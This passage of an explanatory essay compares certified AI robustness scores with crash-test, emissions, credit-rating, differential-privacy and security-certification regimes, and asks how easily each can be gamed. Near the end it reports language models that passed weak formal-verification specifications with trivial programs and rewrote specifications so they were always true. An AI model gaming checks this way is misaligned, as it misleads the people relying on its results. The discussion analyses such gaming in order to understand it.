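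Testing every new design is expensive, so IIHS accepts some crash data from carmakers, with occasional audits. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) bases eligibility on a company's record. A carmaker that IIHS has never rated can submit only a passenger-side test, and only after IIHS has run the driver-side test itself and rated the car good. IIHS accepts no carmaker data for its newest frontal test.

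### Official emissions and the road

A European car's official CO2 figure determines whether its maker meets a legal target and often how much tax its owner pays. Carmakers can choose which member state's authority approves a model, and they pay for the test. Until 2017 the laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a fixed sequence of speeds that engineers knew in advance. The rules also allowed carmakers to charge the battery before the test and declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one.

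The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has long compared official figures with actual fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, give the excess of road emissions over official ones for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids:

| Cars first registered in | Official test | Excess on the road |
|---|---|---|
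| 2001 | NEDC | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | about 37% |
| 2018 | WLTP | about 8% |
| 2021–2023 | WLTP | about 11–12% |

Europe began phasing in a more realistic laboratory test, the WLTP, in 2017. The real-world figures for cars tested under it come from drivers who log their fuel use on a website. The fuel meters now required in new cars show a larger excess over the test results, of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023.

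Carmakers got credit for emissions cuts that mostly did not happen on the road. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions of these cars fell by 19.5% and road emissions by 5.8%, according to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024). In 2017, ICCT researchers expected the new test to cut the gap by about half but warned that its loopholes could let the gap grow again, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported. The gap did grow again, though the initial cut was larger than they expected. From 2018 to 2023, the official average for all cars except zero-emission ones fell by 16%, while their estimated road emissions fell by 1%.

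Plug-in hybrids account for much of that difference. Their official figure depends on an assumed share of distance driven on battery power. Suppose a car emits nothing on the battery and 170 grams per kilometre on the engine. If regulators assume 85% of the distance is electric, its official figure is about 25 grams. If its owner drives only 15% of the distance on the battery, it emits about 145. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* cites an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment that found similar averages for cars registered in 2024, with 145 grams on the road against 24 official. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, and carmakers want it to cancel the correction. The laboratory measurements may be accurate, because the error comes from the assumed share of electric driving, which the test doesn't check.

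Volkswagen went further and broke the law by selling about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

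Repeating the official test would never have exposed Volkswagen's software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that regulators found it after researchers at West Virginia University, working with ICCT, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in actual use. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. EPA added screening for such software to its checks.

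In *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014), Vicente Franco and colleagues at ICCT analysed road measurements of 15 cars and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the EU limit. Since September 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a NOx test on public roads with portable equipment. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU has since lowered that allowance. The TRUE Initiative, which measures exhaust from passing cars with roadside sensors, later found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the road test.

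The road test's limit applies to any trip within a broad range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so there is no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise. CO2 has no such limit. Díaz and colleagues want the EU to use cars' fuel meters instead, and to lower a carmaker's future CO2 target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its cars' official and real-world emissions.

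### Credit ratings and the issuers who pay for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

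The conflict became more serious with mortgage securities, because issuers could design them around the rating. An issuer might pool $100 million of mortgages and sell the right to the first repayments as an $80 million AAA security. Its buyers lose nothing until losses on the pool exceed $20 million. AAA securities pay less interest, so the issuer wants that part to be as large as possible. Agencies made their rating models available to issuers, who could adjust a deal until the AAA part was just small enough to pass. Many investors faced rules that favoured or required high ratings, which made an AAA rating even more valuable.

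Issuers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ones they used. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's rating is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. The higher of two ratings is then 0.56 steps too high on average, and the highest of three is 0.85 steps too high. The effect is larger for complicated securities, because agencies disagree more about them.

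Credit rating agencies were not always neutral. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities built largely from other securities, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that a leading agency had often rated a larger share of a deal AAA than its own main model supported, and that deals with larger adjustments to the model's result later suffered worse downgrades. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had chosen the agency offering the highest rating.

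The problem came to light when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), calculated that AAA securities backed directly by private home mortgages had nevertheless lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, and they consider the misrating of these securities modest. The deals that Griffin and Tang studied were riskier, since they often consisted of the weaker parts of earlier deals and depended heavily on those parts not failing together.

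In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that competition between agencies made ratings worse. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bonds, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that Fitch's share differed between industries for reasons that also affected ratings. They found no ratings inflation after accounting for those reasons.

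The evidence against competition is stronger for complicated products. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018), Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent found that new agencies rated commercial mortgage securities higher than established agencies did, and that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. But competition can help if the new agency has different customers. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover it.

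The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made American credit rating agencies easier to sue and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied corporate bonds in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) and found that after the Act, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The threat of lawsuits apparently made the agencies more cautious but not more accurate.

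### What changes when the rating is a proof

Certified robustness scores also come from a test known in advance. Vendors know the usual distance measures and perturbation limits, and certified training optimizes for them as directly as Toyota designed for the driver's-side crash test. A vendor that chooses its own threat model has even more freedom than a debt issuer choosing a rating agency.

Shopping for the highest score is less of a problem with sound verifiers than with credit agencies, where it selects the most favourable error. If three sound verifiers certify 58%, 61% and 64% of the same test inputs for the same model and limit, all three figures are lower bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the vendor can honestly publish 64%, the tightest of them. This no longer holds if one of the verifiers has a bug that produces false proofs, because that verifier will tend to report the highest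 score.

A pass mark could work better for certified scores than for mortgage securities. Issuers wanted the AAA part to be as large as possible, so they used up whatever safety margin the rating model allowed. A vendor that has to reach 60% certified accuracy also has little reason to go beyond it. But raising certified accuracy often lowers natural accuracy, so a vendor that can stop at 60% may ship a better product than one competing for the highest certified score. The buyer has to set the mark high enough for its own risks, since most vendors will probably score just above it.

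The largest difference is in what the test covers. A crash test samples a single event. Luu describes how IIHS crashed a second Dodge Dart because the cameras had lost power during the first test. The driver's door tore off its hinges and opened in the second crash but not in the first, so the first test alone would have missed the failure. A sound certificate for a picture covers every altered version within the limit, so a model can't perform well on the versions someone tested and badly on the rest.

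But certified accuracy is still measured on a sample of pictures. CIFAR-10's test pictures are public, and a dishonest vendor could train its model on them. The certificates would all be valid, but the certified accuracy would be a poor guide to the model's performance on new pictures. This is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's software, and the remedy is likewise to test under conditions the vendor hasn't seen. Doing so costs much less than measuring exhaust on the road, since the buyer needs only some freshly labelled pictures and computing time.

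On handwritten digits at a limit of 0.1, the best certified accuracy is already around 98.5%, much like the original side crash test when 99% of vehicles were rated good. Revising the test would be easier than it is for cars, because an evaluator can run the same models at a new limit without building a new barrier. Doing this once before announcing the change would show which vendors had built in robustness beyond the old limit, as the first small-overlap crash tests did for Volvo. Vendors would then need time to retrain their models, and buyers would have to compare old and new scores carefully.

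Certified robustness lacks an independent record of results. Death statistics showed that crash ratings were useful, fuel logs showed that CO2 figures were unreliable, and defaults showed the same of mortgage ratings. Companies seldom publish how often attackers fool their models, and many successful attacks go unnoticed. Even a published attack would not refute a certificate if it exceeded the certificate's stated limit. Insurers that cover losses from attacks on models would have a reason to collect data on them, just as car insurers had a reason to pay for crash tests.

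## Ratings backed by formal methods: privacy, security evaluation and verified software

Buyers relied on mathematical guarantees long before anyone could certify a neural network. Apple and Google have advertised privacy protections backed by proofs, governments buy products with security certificates whose highest level requires formal verification, and engineers can buy a compiler whose developers proved it correct. The proved parts have held up well, and most of the problems came from things the proofs didn't cover.

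### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data, usually by adding random noise. Suppose an app asks its users whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each phone sends the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. A single "yes" is therefore weak evidence that its sender has taken drugs. But if 40% of a million phones send "yes", the company can calculate that about 28% of its users have taken drugs, because it knows how often the answers are wrong.

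The strength of the guarantee is a number called epsilon, or ε. A method M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D1 and D2 that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

probability that M(D1) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D2) is in S

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. In the survey, someone who has taken drugs is 73/27, or 2.7, times as likely to send "yes" as someone who hasn't. Since e¹ is 2.72, the survey has an ε of 1. At an ε of 8, the factor is e⁸, or 2,981, and only about one answer in 3,000 would be wrong. The last column of the table gives the most an attacker can learn from one result after starting with a 50% guess:

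| ε | e^ε | Attacker's certainty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an ε of up to 1 as strong in most cases. It notes that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that values near the top of that range don't always provide meaningful privacy.

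A small ε guarantees strong privacy, but a system with a large ε may be harmless or terrible. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) compares two ways to find out how many people in a database floss. One publishes everybody's name and flossing habits, the other only the exact total. Both have an infinite ε because neither adds noise, but the total alone reveals far less.

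### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy when collecting some data from users' devices, but it didn't publish its settings. Tang, Korolova and colleagues recovered them by reverse-engineering the software on a Mac. They reported in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) that each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in the range researchers commonly use.

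But a device sends many items, and their epsilons add up. The settings allowed the following for the four uses Apple had announced:

| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links to pages inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search suggestions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

In practice the maximum ε was 6 a day on the Mac, which didn't yet collect the links, and 14 a day on an iPhone with a slightly older version of the settings. The allowance was renewed every day with no lifetime limit, so an iPhone could reach 420 in a month. Unused allowance also carried over, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days, and then typed two in each of ten languages, could use up an ε of 20 in the next two days.

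Adding up the epsilons gives an upper limit on the privacy loss, and the real loss may be much smaller. *Wired* reported at the time that Apple disputed the findings, partly because the total assumes that someone could link all of a user's reports. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Apple sends the reports without a user or device identifier, and call for research on how much this helps. If it helps a lot, though, users are relying on how Apple handles the reports, which an epsilon of 1 or 2 does not measure.

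Apple could also change the settings without telling anyone. In a test version of the next iPhone operating system, Tang and colleagues found that the daily allowance had risen by at least 29. Apple has since published its settings, which include an ε of 8 for each new word and a limit of two words a day.

### Whose data, and for how long

NIST's draft illustrates the problem using a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the stand publishes its sales with an ε of 1 per transaction, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 609 or 610. It doesn't hide whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those possibilities differ by at least 172 transactions. Their epsilons add up to at least 172, which is too large to give any useful protection.

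The unit of privacy is what a differential privacy guarantee protects, and Near and Darais think it matters more in many ways than ε itself. They recommend protecting all of a person's data together as the safest default. A guarantee that applies to each month separately protects what someone did in one month, but not a habit that shows up every month. Similarly, taxi records protected trip by trip can still reveal where a regular passenger lives.

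Even a guarantee for whole users may not protect all of them equally. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a data release whose designers promised a given ε to 99% of users and less protection to the most active 1%. Adding inactive accounts to such a dataset would keep the 99% promise true but weaken everyone's protection, because more of the real users would then count as unusually active.

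Many guarantees also have a second number, δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be stated as an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 1 in 100, or as an ε of 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A seller who advertises only ε would choose 1.45. But a guarantee with a δ of 1 in 100 is weak, because a method that picks one of 101 people at random and publishes that person's data in full would satisfy it.

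### A language model sold on its epsilon

Google released VaultGemma, a small language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. The company trained it from scratch with differential privacy, which limits how much any single piece of training text can influence the model. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page lists the guarantee as "ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1e-10" under the heading "Helps ensure privacy compliance".

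The page also describes the guarantee as "sequence-level", a detail that a compliance officer could easily overlook. A sequence is 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words. *VaultGemma*, the technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), states that the training data could include the same document up to seven times and that repeated sequences count as separate units. If a letter with someone's medical history fits in one sequence and appears seven times, simple addition gives an ε of 14 for the letter, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. The total is higher if other pages mention the same illness.

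Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences. They say that protecting whole users would be better where developers know which data belongs to which user. Developers rarely know this for text from the web, so a guarantee per sequence may have been the best that Google could offer.

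The choice of test text affected the results as well. To look for memorized text, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, drawn evenly from different sources, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test with about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text:

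| Model | Passages completed word for word |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 10.9% |

The guarantee never covered text that occurs many times, so this doesn't contradict it. VaultGemma still reproduced about 30% less than the other two models, so the training probably helped. Much of what people copy five times or more is public anyway. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts asking for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. They say they can't tell whether the model had memorized these, because they don't have its training data.

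As with certified training, the guarantee made the model less capable. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Google's ordinary model of the same size answered 40%. Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of models from about five years earlier.

### Publishing the settings

Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her co-authors had anticipated the problem of incomparable numbers. In 2016 they interviewed 11 people at all seven organizations they knew to be using the method. One organization had a total ε of 0.1, which the interviewee called "an arbitrary choice". Another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Only one approach started with what an attacker might do and calculated the ε needed to prevent it. Nearly all the others favoured useful data over privacy.

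Dwork and colleagues warned of "privacy theatre", in which a company uses the method so weakly that it offers little or no protection. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry in which every organization would have to disclose:

- the ways in which a person's data can influence what others see
- what the guarantee protects, such as one event or a whole user history
- the ε for each protected item
- the "burn rate", meaning how much privacy each user loses per unit of time
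- the total loss at which the organization stops using the data
- the variant of differential privacy
- the reasons for all these choices

If a public register had listed the burn rate, nobody would have had to reverse-engineer macOS to learn the figure of 16 a day. But Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would disclose such details voluntarily, and wanted a law to require it. They cite earlier research in which people were more likely to buy from a website that had a privacy policy, although any website can post one.

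A voluntary registry of differential privacy deployments now exists. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced it, and *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for NIST to host it. The group was still revising that plan in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft have entries, but Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the information as self-reported.

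*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype registry of 21 real systems, which was tested with 16 practitioners. They liked it, but worried about the work and risk of making their choices public, and about who would check the entries. The prototype has three levels of disclosure, and the lowest requires only basic facts such as the product's name, purpose and region, without an ε. This makes it easier for companies to join, but a company could advertise that its product is "in the registry" without disclosing how private it is.

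NIST published the final version of its guidance, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025 and says it should help organizations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, said there is no simple answer to how much privacy to trade for usefulness. Near and Darais wrote in the draft that they saw it as a first step towards a standard, and that a certificate could then tell non-experts that a system is robust without their having to understand the details. Security products have had such certificates for decades.

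### A high level for a narrow claim

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. An evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the vendor identifies the product and its configuration, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, checks the product against this document. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

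The best-known part of the certificate is the evaluation assurance level, or EAL. It runs from EAL1, for which the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims in the security target. A less secure product with modest claims can therefore get a higher level than a more secure product with ambitious claims.

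Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, with an added requirement for how the company handles flaws. Microsoft had chosen to meet an existing set of requirements, the US National Security Agency's Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which a computer on the internet does not have, and was not meant to stop determined, well-funded attackers. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro concluded in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) that the certificate gave good reason to believe that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

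Narrow claims can be sensible. The Fort Fox data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only, is certified at EAL7 with additions. Formal verification was practical because the device does one simple thing, and a buyer who needs exactly that gets good value. Buyers go wrong when they compare the EAL7 of a data diode with the EAL4 of an operating system, or ask for "EAL4 or higher" without reading the security target.

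Government purchasing encouraged that habit. From July 2002, US policy required agencies to choose evaluated products when buying commercial security software and hardware for national security systems. A vendor selling to these agencies needed a certificate, but gained little from choosing a difficult security target or a strict laboratory. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson argued that vendors could shop around for an easy evaluation, much as bond issuers shopped for ratings. Unlike a rating agency, the laboratory has a national authority checking its work, which should limit the damage.

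Even evaluations at the highest levels have missed serious flaws. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues found that a software library in Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys that an attacker could break using only the public key. The chips had been certified at EAL5 and above, and Estonia had to block the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche found another flaw in Infineon's chips, which about 80 high-level evaluations had missed over 14 years. An attacker with physical access to the chip could recover a secret key by measuring small differences in how long a calculation took. A formal model of a chip's security rules usually leaves out timing, so verifying the model wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

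The authorities have since moved away from letting vendors define the task. The US scheme stopped using assurance levels and now requires products to match a detailed profile for their type, with set tests. Under an international agreement revised in 2014, countries generally accept each other's certificates only if they follow a jointly written profile or go no higher than EAL2, down from EAL4 previously. These rules make products of the same type easier to compare, although vendors help write the profiles and a new type of product may have to wait for one.

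### The compiler that random tests couldn't break

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, and a bug in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler, together with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated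 others.

Yang and colleagues also found six mistranslations in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the source code. The proof didn't yet cover the front end, but Leroy's team then extended it to the steps where these errors had occurred. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers.

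After that, Csmith tested the version of CompCert then in development for about six years of processor time without finding another mistranslation. In every other compiler, it had found bugs in the middle stages, where most optimization takes place. At least 66 of the 79 GCC bugs and 149 of the 202 LLVM bugs that Yang and colleagues reported were in the middle and final stages, which CompCert's proof largely covers. The proof thus seems to have prevented the most common kinds of bug, though CompCert also attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so there are fewer places where bugs could occur.

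### Sixteen bugs around the proof

The other well-known study looked at verified software that has to deal with networks and disks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and its developers had proved that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense. By reading and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

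| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A crash while the server was saving its state could lose data |
| Specification | 3 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still satisfy the specification |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with each other. These rules are notoriously hard to get right, so this is a success for the proofs. But bugs elsewhere in the system can still lose a customer's data. Several bugs in the connecting code broke an assumption of the proof. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that the network would not deliver a message twice, but the real network could, and the copies of the data could then become inconsistent.

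The two bugs in the tools resemble the false proofs from neural-network verifiers. Fonseca and colleagues found many bugs in the connecting code. The cruder ones, such as servers that crashed when a packet was too large, probably remained because the three systems were prototypes, and a company selling such a system would probably have tested that code more carefully. Commercial testing is less likely to catch a gap in the specification, because the system then does exactly what its developers specified.

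### Where failures go after a proof

A protocol can have a correct security proof and still be open to attack, as happened with Wi-Fi. In 2005, researchers proved that the four-way handshake, the procedure by which a device and a router agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The key stayed secret, so the proof still held, but it did not cover when a device should install the key.

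The failures that remain after a proof are therefore mostly in its assumptions, the wording of the property and the code around the verified part. How much the proof helps depends on how many failures were in the verified part to begin with, which for a compiler was most of them. For a model such as VaultGemma, the main worry may be facts that appear on many pages, so a guarantee for each sequence covers a smaller share of the risk.

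It also depends on who controls the unproved part. CompCert's developers wanted their compiler to be correct, so they extended the proof to address the bugs. A seller who competes on ε has other options, such as protecting single events instead of people or resetting the privacy budget every day. Both keep the advertised ε low without a false statement or a mathematical error.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that concentrates on the boundaries of the verified code, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A certified image classifier has similar boundaries. Its certificates apply to the pixel values that reach the network, but the product may crop, resize and compress the camera's picture first. The certificates remain valid even if the cropping code cuts off half of a traffic sign. A tester with only a few days would probably find more problems by testing that code than by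 attacking the network within its certified limit.

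## Do verified scores resist gaming better than benchmarks?

Verified scores are much harder to inflate than benchmark scores. If the verifier is sound, a seller can't overstate how often a model has the stated property, whereas researchers who relied on attacks have repeatedly overstated it, mostly by accident. But a seller can still choose a property that matters little to the buyer, and has more reason to do so when the score can't be inflated.

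### Which way the errors run

If the verifier is sound, a model's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its adversarial accuracy. Suppose a model labels 80% of unaltered test pictures correctly and is truly robust on 50%. Its seller can raise adversarial accuracy to as much as 80% without making the model safer, by running weak attacks or by building the network so that the usual attacks fail. The seller might also raise certified accuracy from 30% to 50% with a better verifier or a network that is easier to verify, but going above 50% would require a more robust model.

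If the verifier was sound, a buyer can still rely on the certified accuracy in a five-year-old data sheet, because better verifiers can only raise it. New attacks can only lower the model's adversarial accuracy, so the buyer should have the model attacked again before trusting that figure.

Attack-based scores have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports breaking seven of nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, although the defences' developers had tried to test them with attacks designed for each one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers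 with one standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

Most of these researchers presumably did not mean to deceive anyone. Carlini and colleagues think much of the problem comes from the difficulty of evaluating security. A seller who wants a flattering score would find it even easier to produce one.

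Standard sets of attacks have since reduced the problem. RobustBench lists accuracy under its own set alongside the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved. In 2024, researchers added a component called MeanSparse to the top model on its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% under the standard attacks, but an attack adapted to the new component reduced it to 73.10%, which put the altered model in second place. On the CIFAR-100 list, RobustBench gives 42.67% for the original model, 44.78% for the altered one under the standard attacks, and 42.25% under the adapted attack. The whole gain disappeared in both cases. An error of two or three points is much less serious than a broken defence, but it was enough to decide first place.

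Croce and colleagues nevertheless prefer attacks to proofs for their ranking. They argue that certified methods often badly underestimate robustness, especially when the developer didn't train the model for certification, and that attacks usually give more accurate estimates. To keep the attacks reliable, they exclude some kinds of model, such as those that use random noise to classify inputs, so models that use randomized smoothing aren't eligible.

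A seller can raise certified accuracy while lowering true robustness. Suppose model A is truly robust on 60% of inputs, but a verifier can prove only 20%. Model B is robust on 45%, and the verifier can prove 44%. A seller who replaces A with B more than doubles the certified score, and every certificate is true, but the product is 15 points less robust. The attack-trained networks in CTBench, which had almost no certified accuracy, may be real examples of model A, but nobody knows their true robustness.

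### Two gaps between a score and safety

The difference between a model's score and how often it does what a buyer needs has two parts. The measurement gap is the score minus the true rate at which the model has the stated property. The specification gap is that true rate minus the rate at which the model does what the buyer needs.

For example, a company might need a traffic-sign reader that copes with stickers, bad light and small pixel changes, and the model might manage all of this on 40% of signs. The stated property covers only pixel changes of up to 2/255, and the model has it on 66% of signs:

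| | Attack-based score | Certified score |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 70% | 64% |
| Measurement gap | +4 points | −2 points |
| Specification gap | +26 points | +26 points |
| What the buyer gets | 40% | 40% |

Proof removes the 4 points of overstatement and leaves the other 26.

When the specification gap is small, removing the measurement gap can make a large difference. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the best of N candidate answers, where a larger N puts more pressure on the verifier. With a verifier that executes the answer, true quality kept improving as N grew, reaching 0.83. With a learned verifier, a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, true quality peaked at about N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's ratings were inflated. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a sound verifier with an imitation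 of one. But executing an answer presumably tests almost exactly what the researchers wanted, while a certificate for small pixel changes is much further from what a buyer wants.

A formal verifier with a bad specification resists gaming much less well. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that was rewarded for writing programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a written specification. Some of the specifications were too weak, and the model learned to satisfy them with programs that returned a constant or did nothing. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be as long as the input, a program that returns the list unsorted will pass. In other tasks, the model found helper functions that already contained the answer and called them. The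 paper attributes these failures to the specifications and the reward, since the verifier had judged the programs correctly.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests how well language models write formally verified programs, reports that models have also cheated by rewriting the specification. A model could replace the condition it had to prove with one that is always true, so the benchmark's designers block changes to the specification. A seller does much the same thing by choosing a threat model after seeing which one suits its product. Fixing the threat model in advance prevents this, but it does not make a weak threat model stronger.

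### Which Goodhart pressures remain

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can destroy its link with the goal. A sound proof weakens some of them but doesn't fully remove any.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the highest score tends to include a large upward error. Suppose vendors' true robust accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the score adds an independent error of the same size. A vendor that scores 60% then has an expected true robust accuracy of only 55%. A buyer who knows how large the errors are can correct for this, so *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest variant to beat. Soundness removes upward errors about the stated property, but some networks are easier to verify than others, so a buyer who picks the highest certified accuracy is partly selecting for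 ease of verification.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values at which it no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Large certified radii have a similar problem, because a large enough radius requires the classifier to keep its label even when the image has changed to show a different digit. Proof doesn't help here, because the property being proved is itself undesirable at that radius.

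In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher could change pupils' grades or train them in test-taking skills. Soundness prevents the equivalent of changing the grades. Certified training is more like teaching test-taking skills, because it tightens a network's bounds whether or not the network becomes more robust. It can raise the score without improving robustness only until the verifier has proved every true robustness claim about the network.

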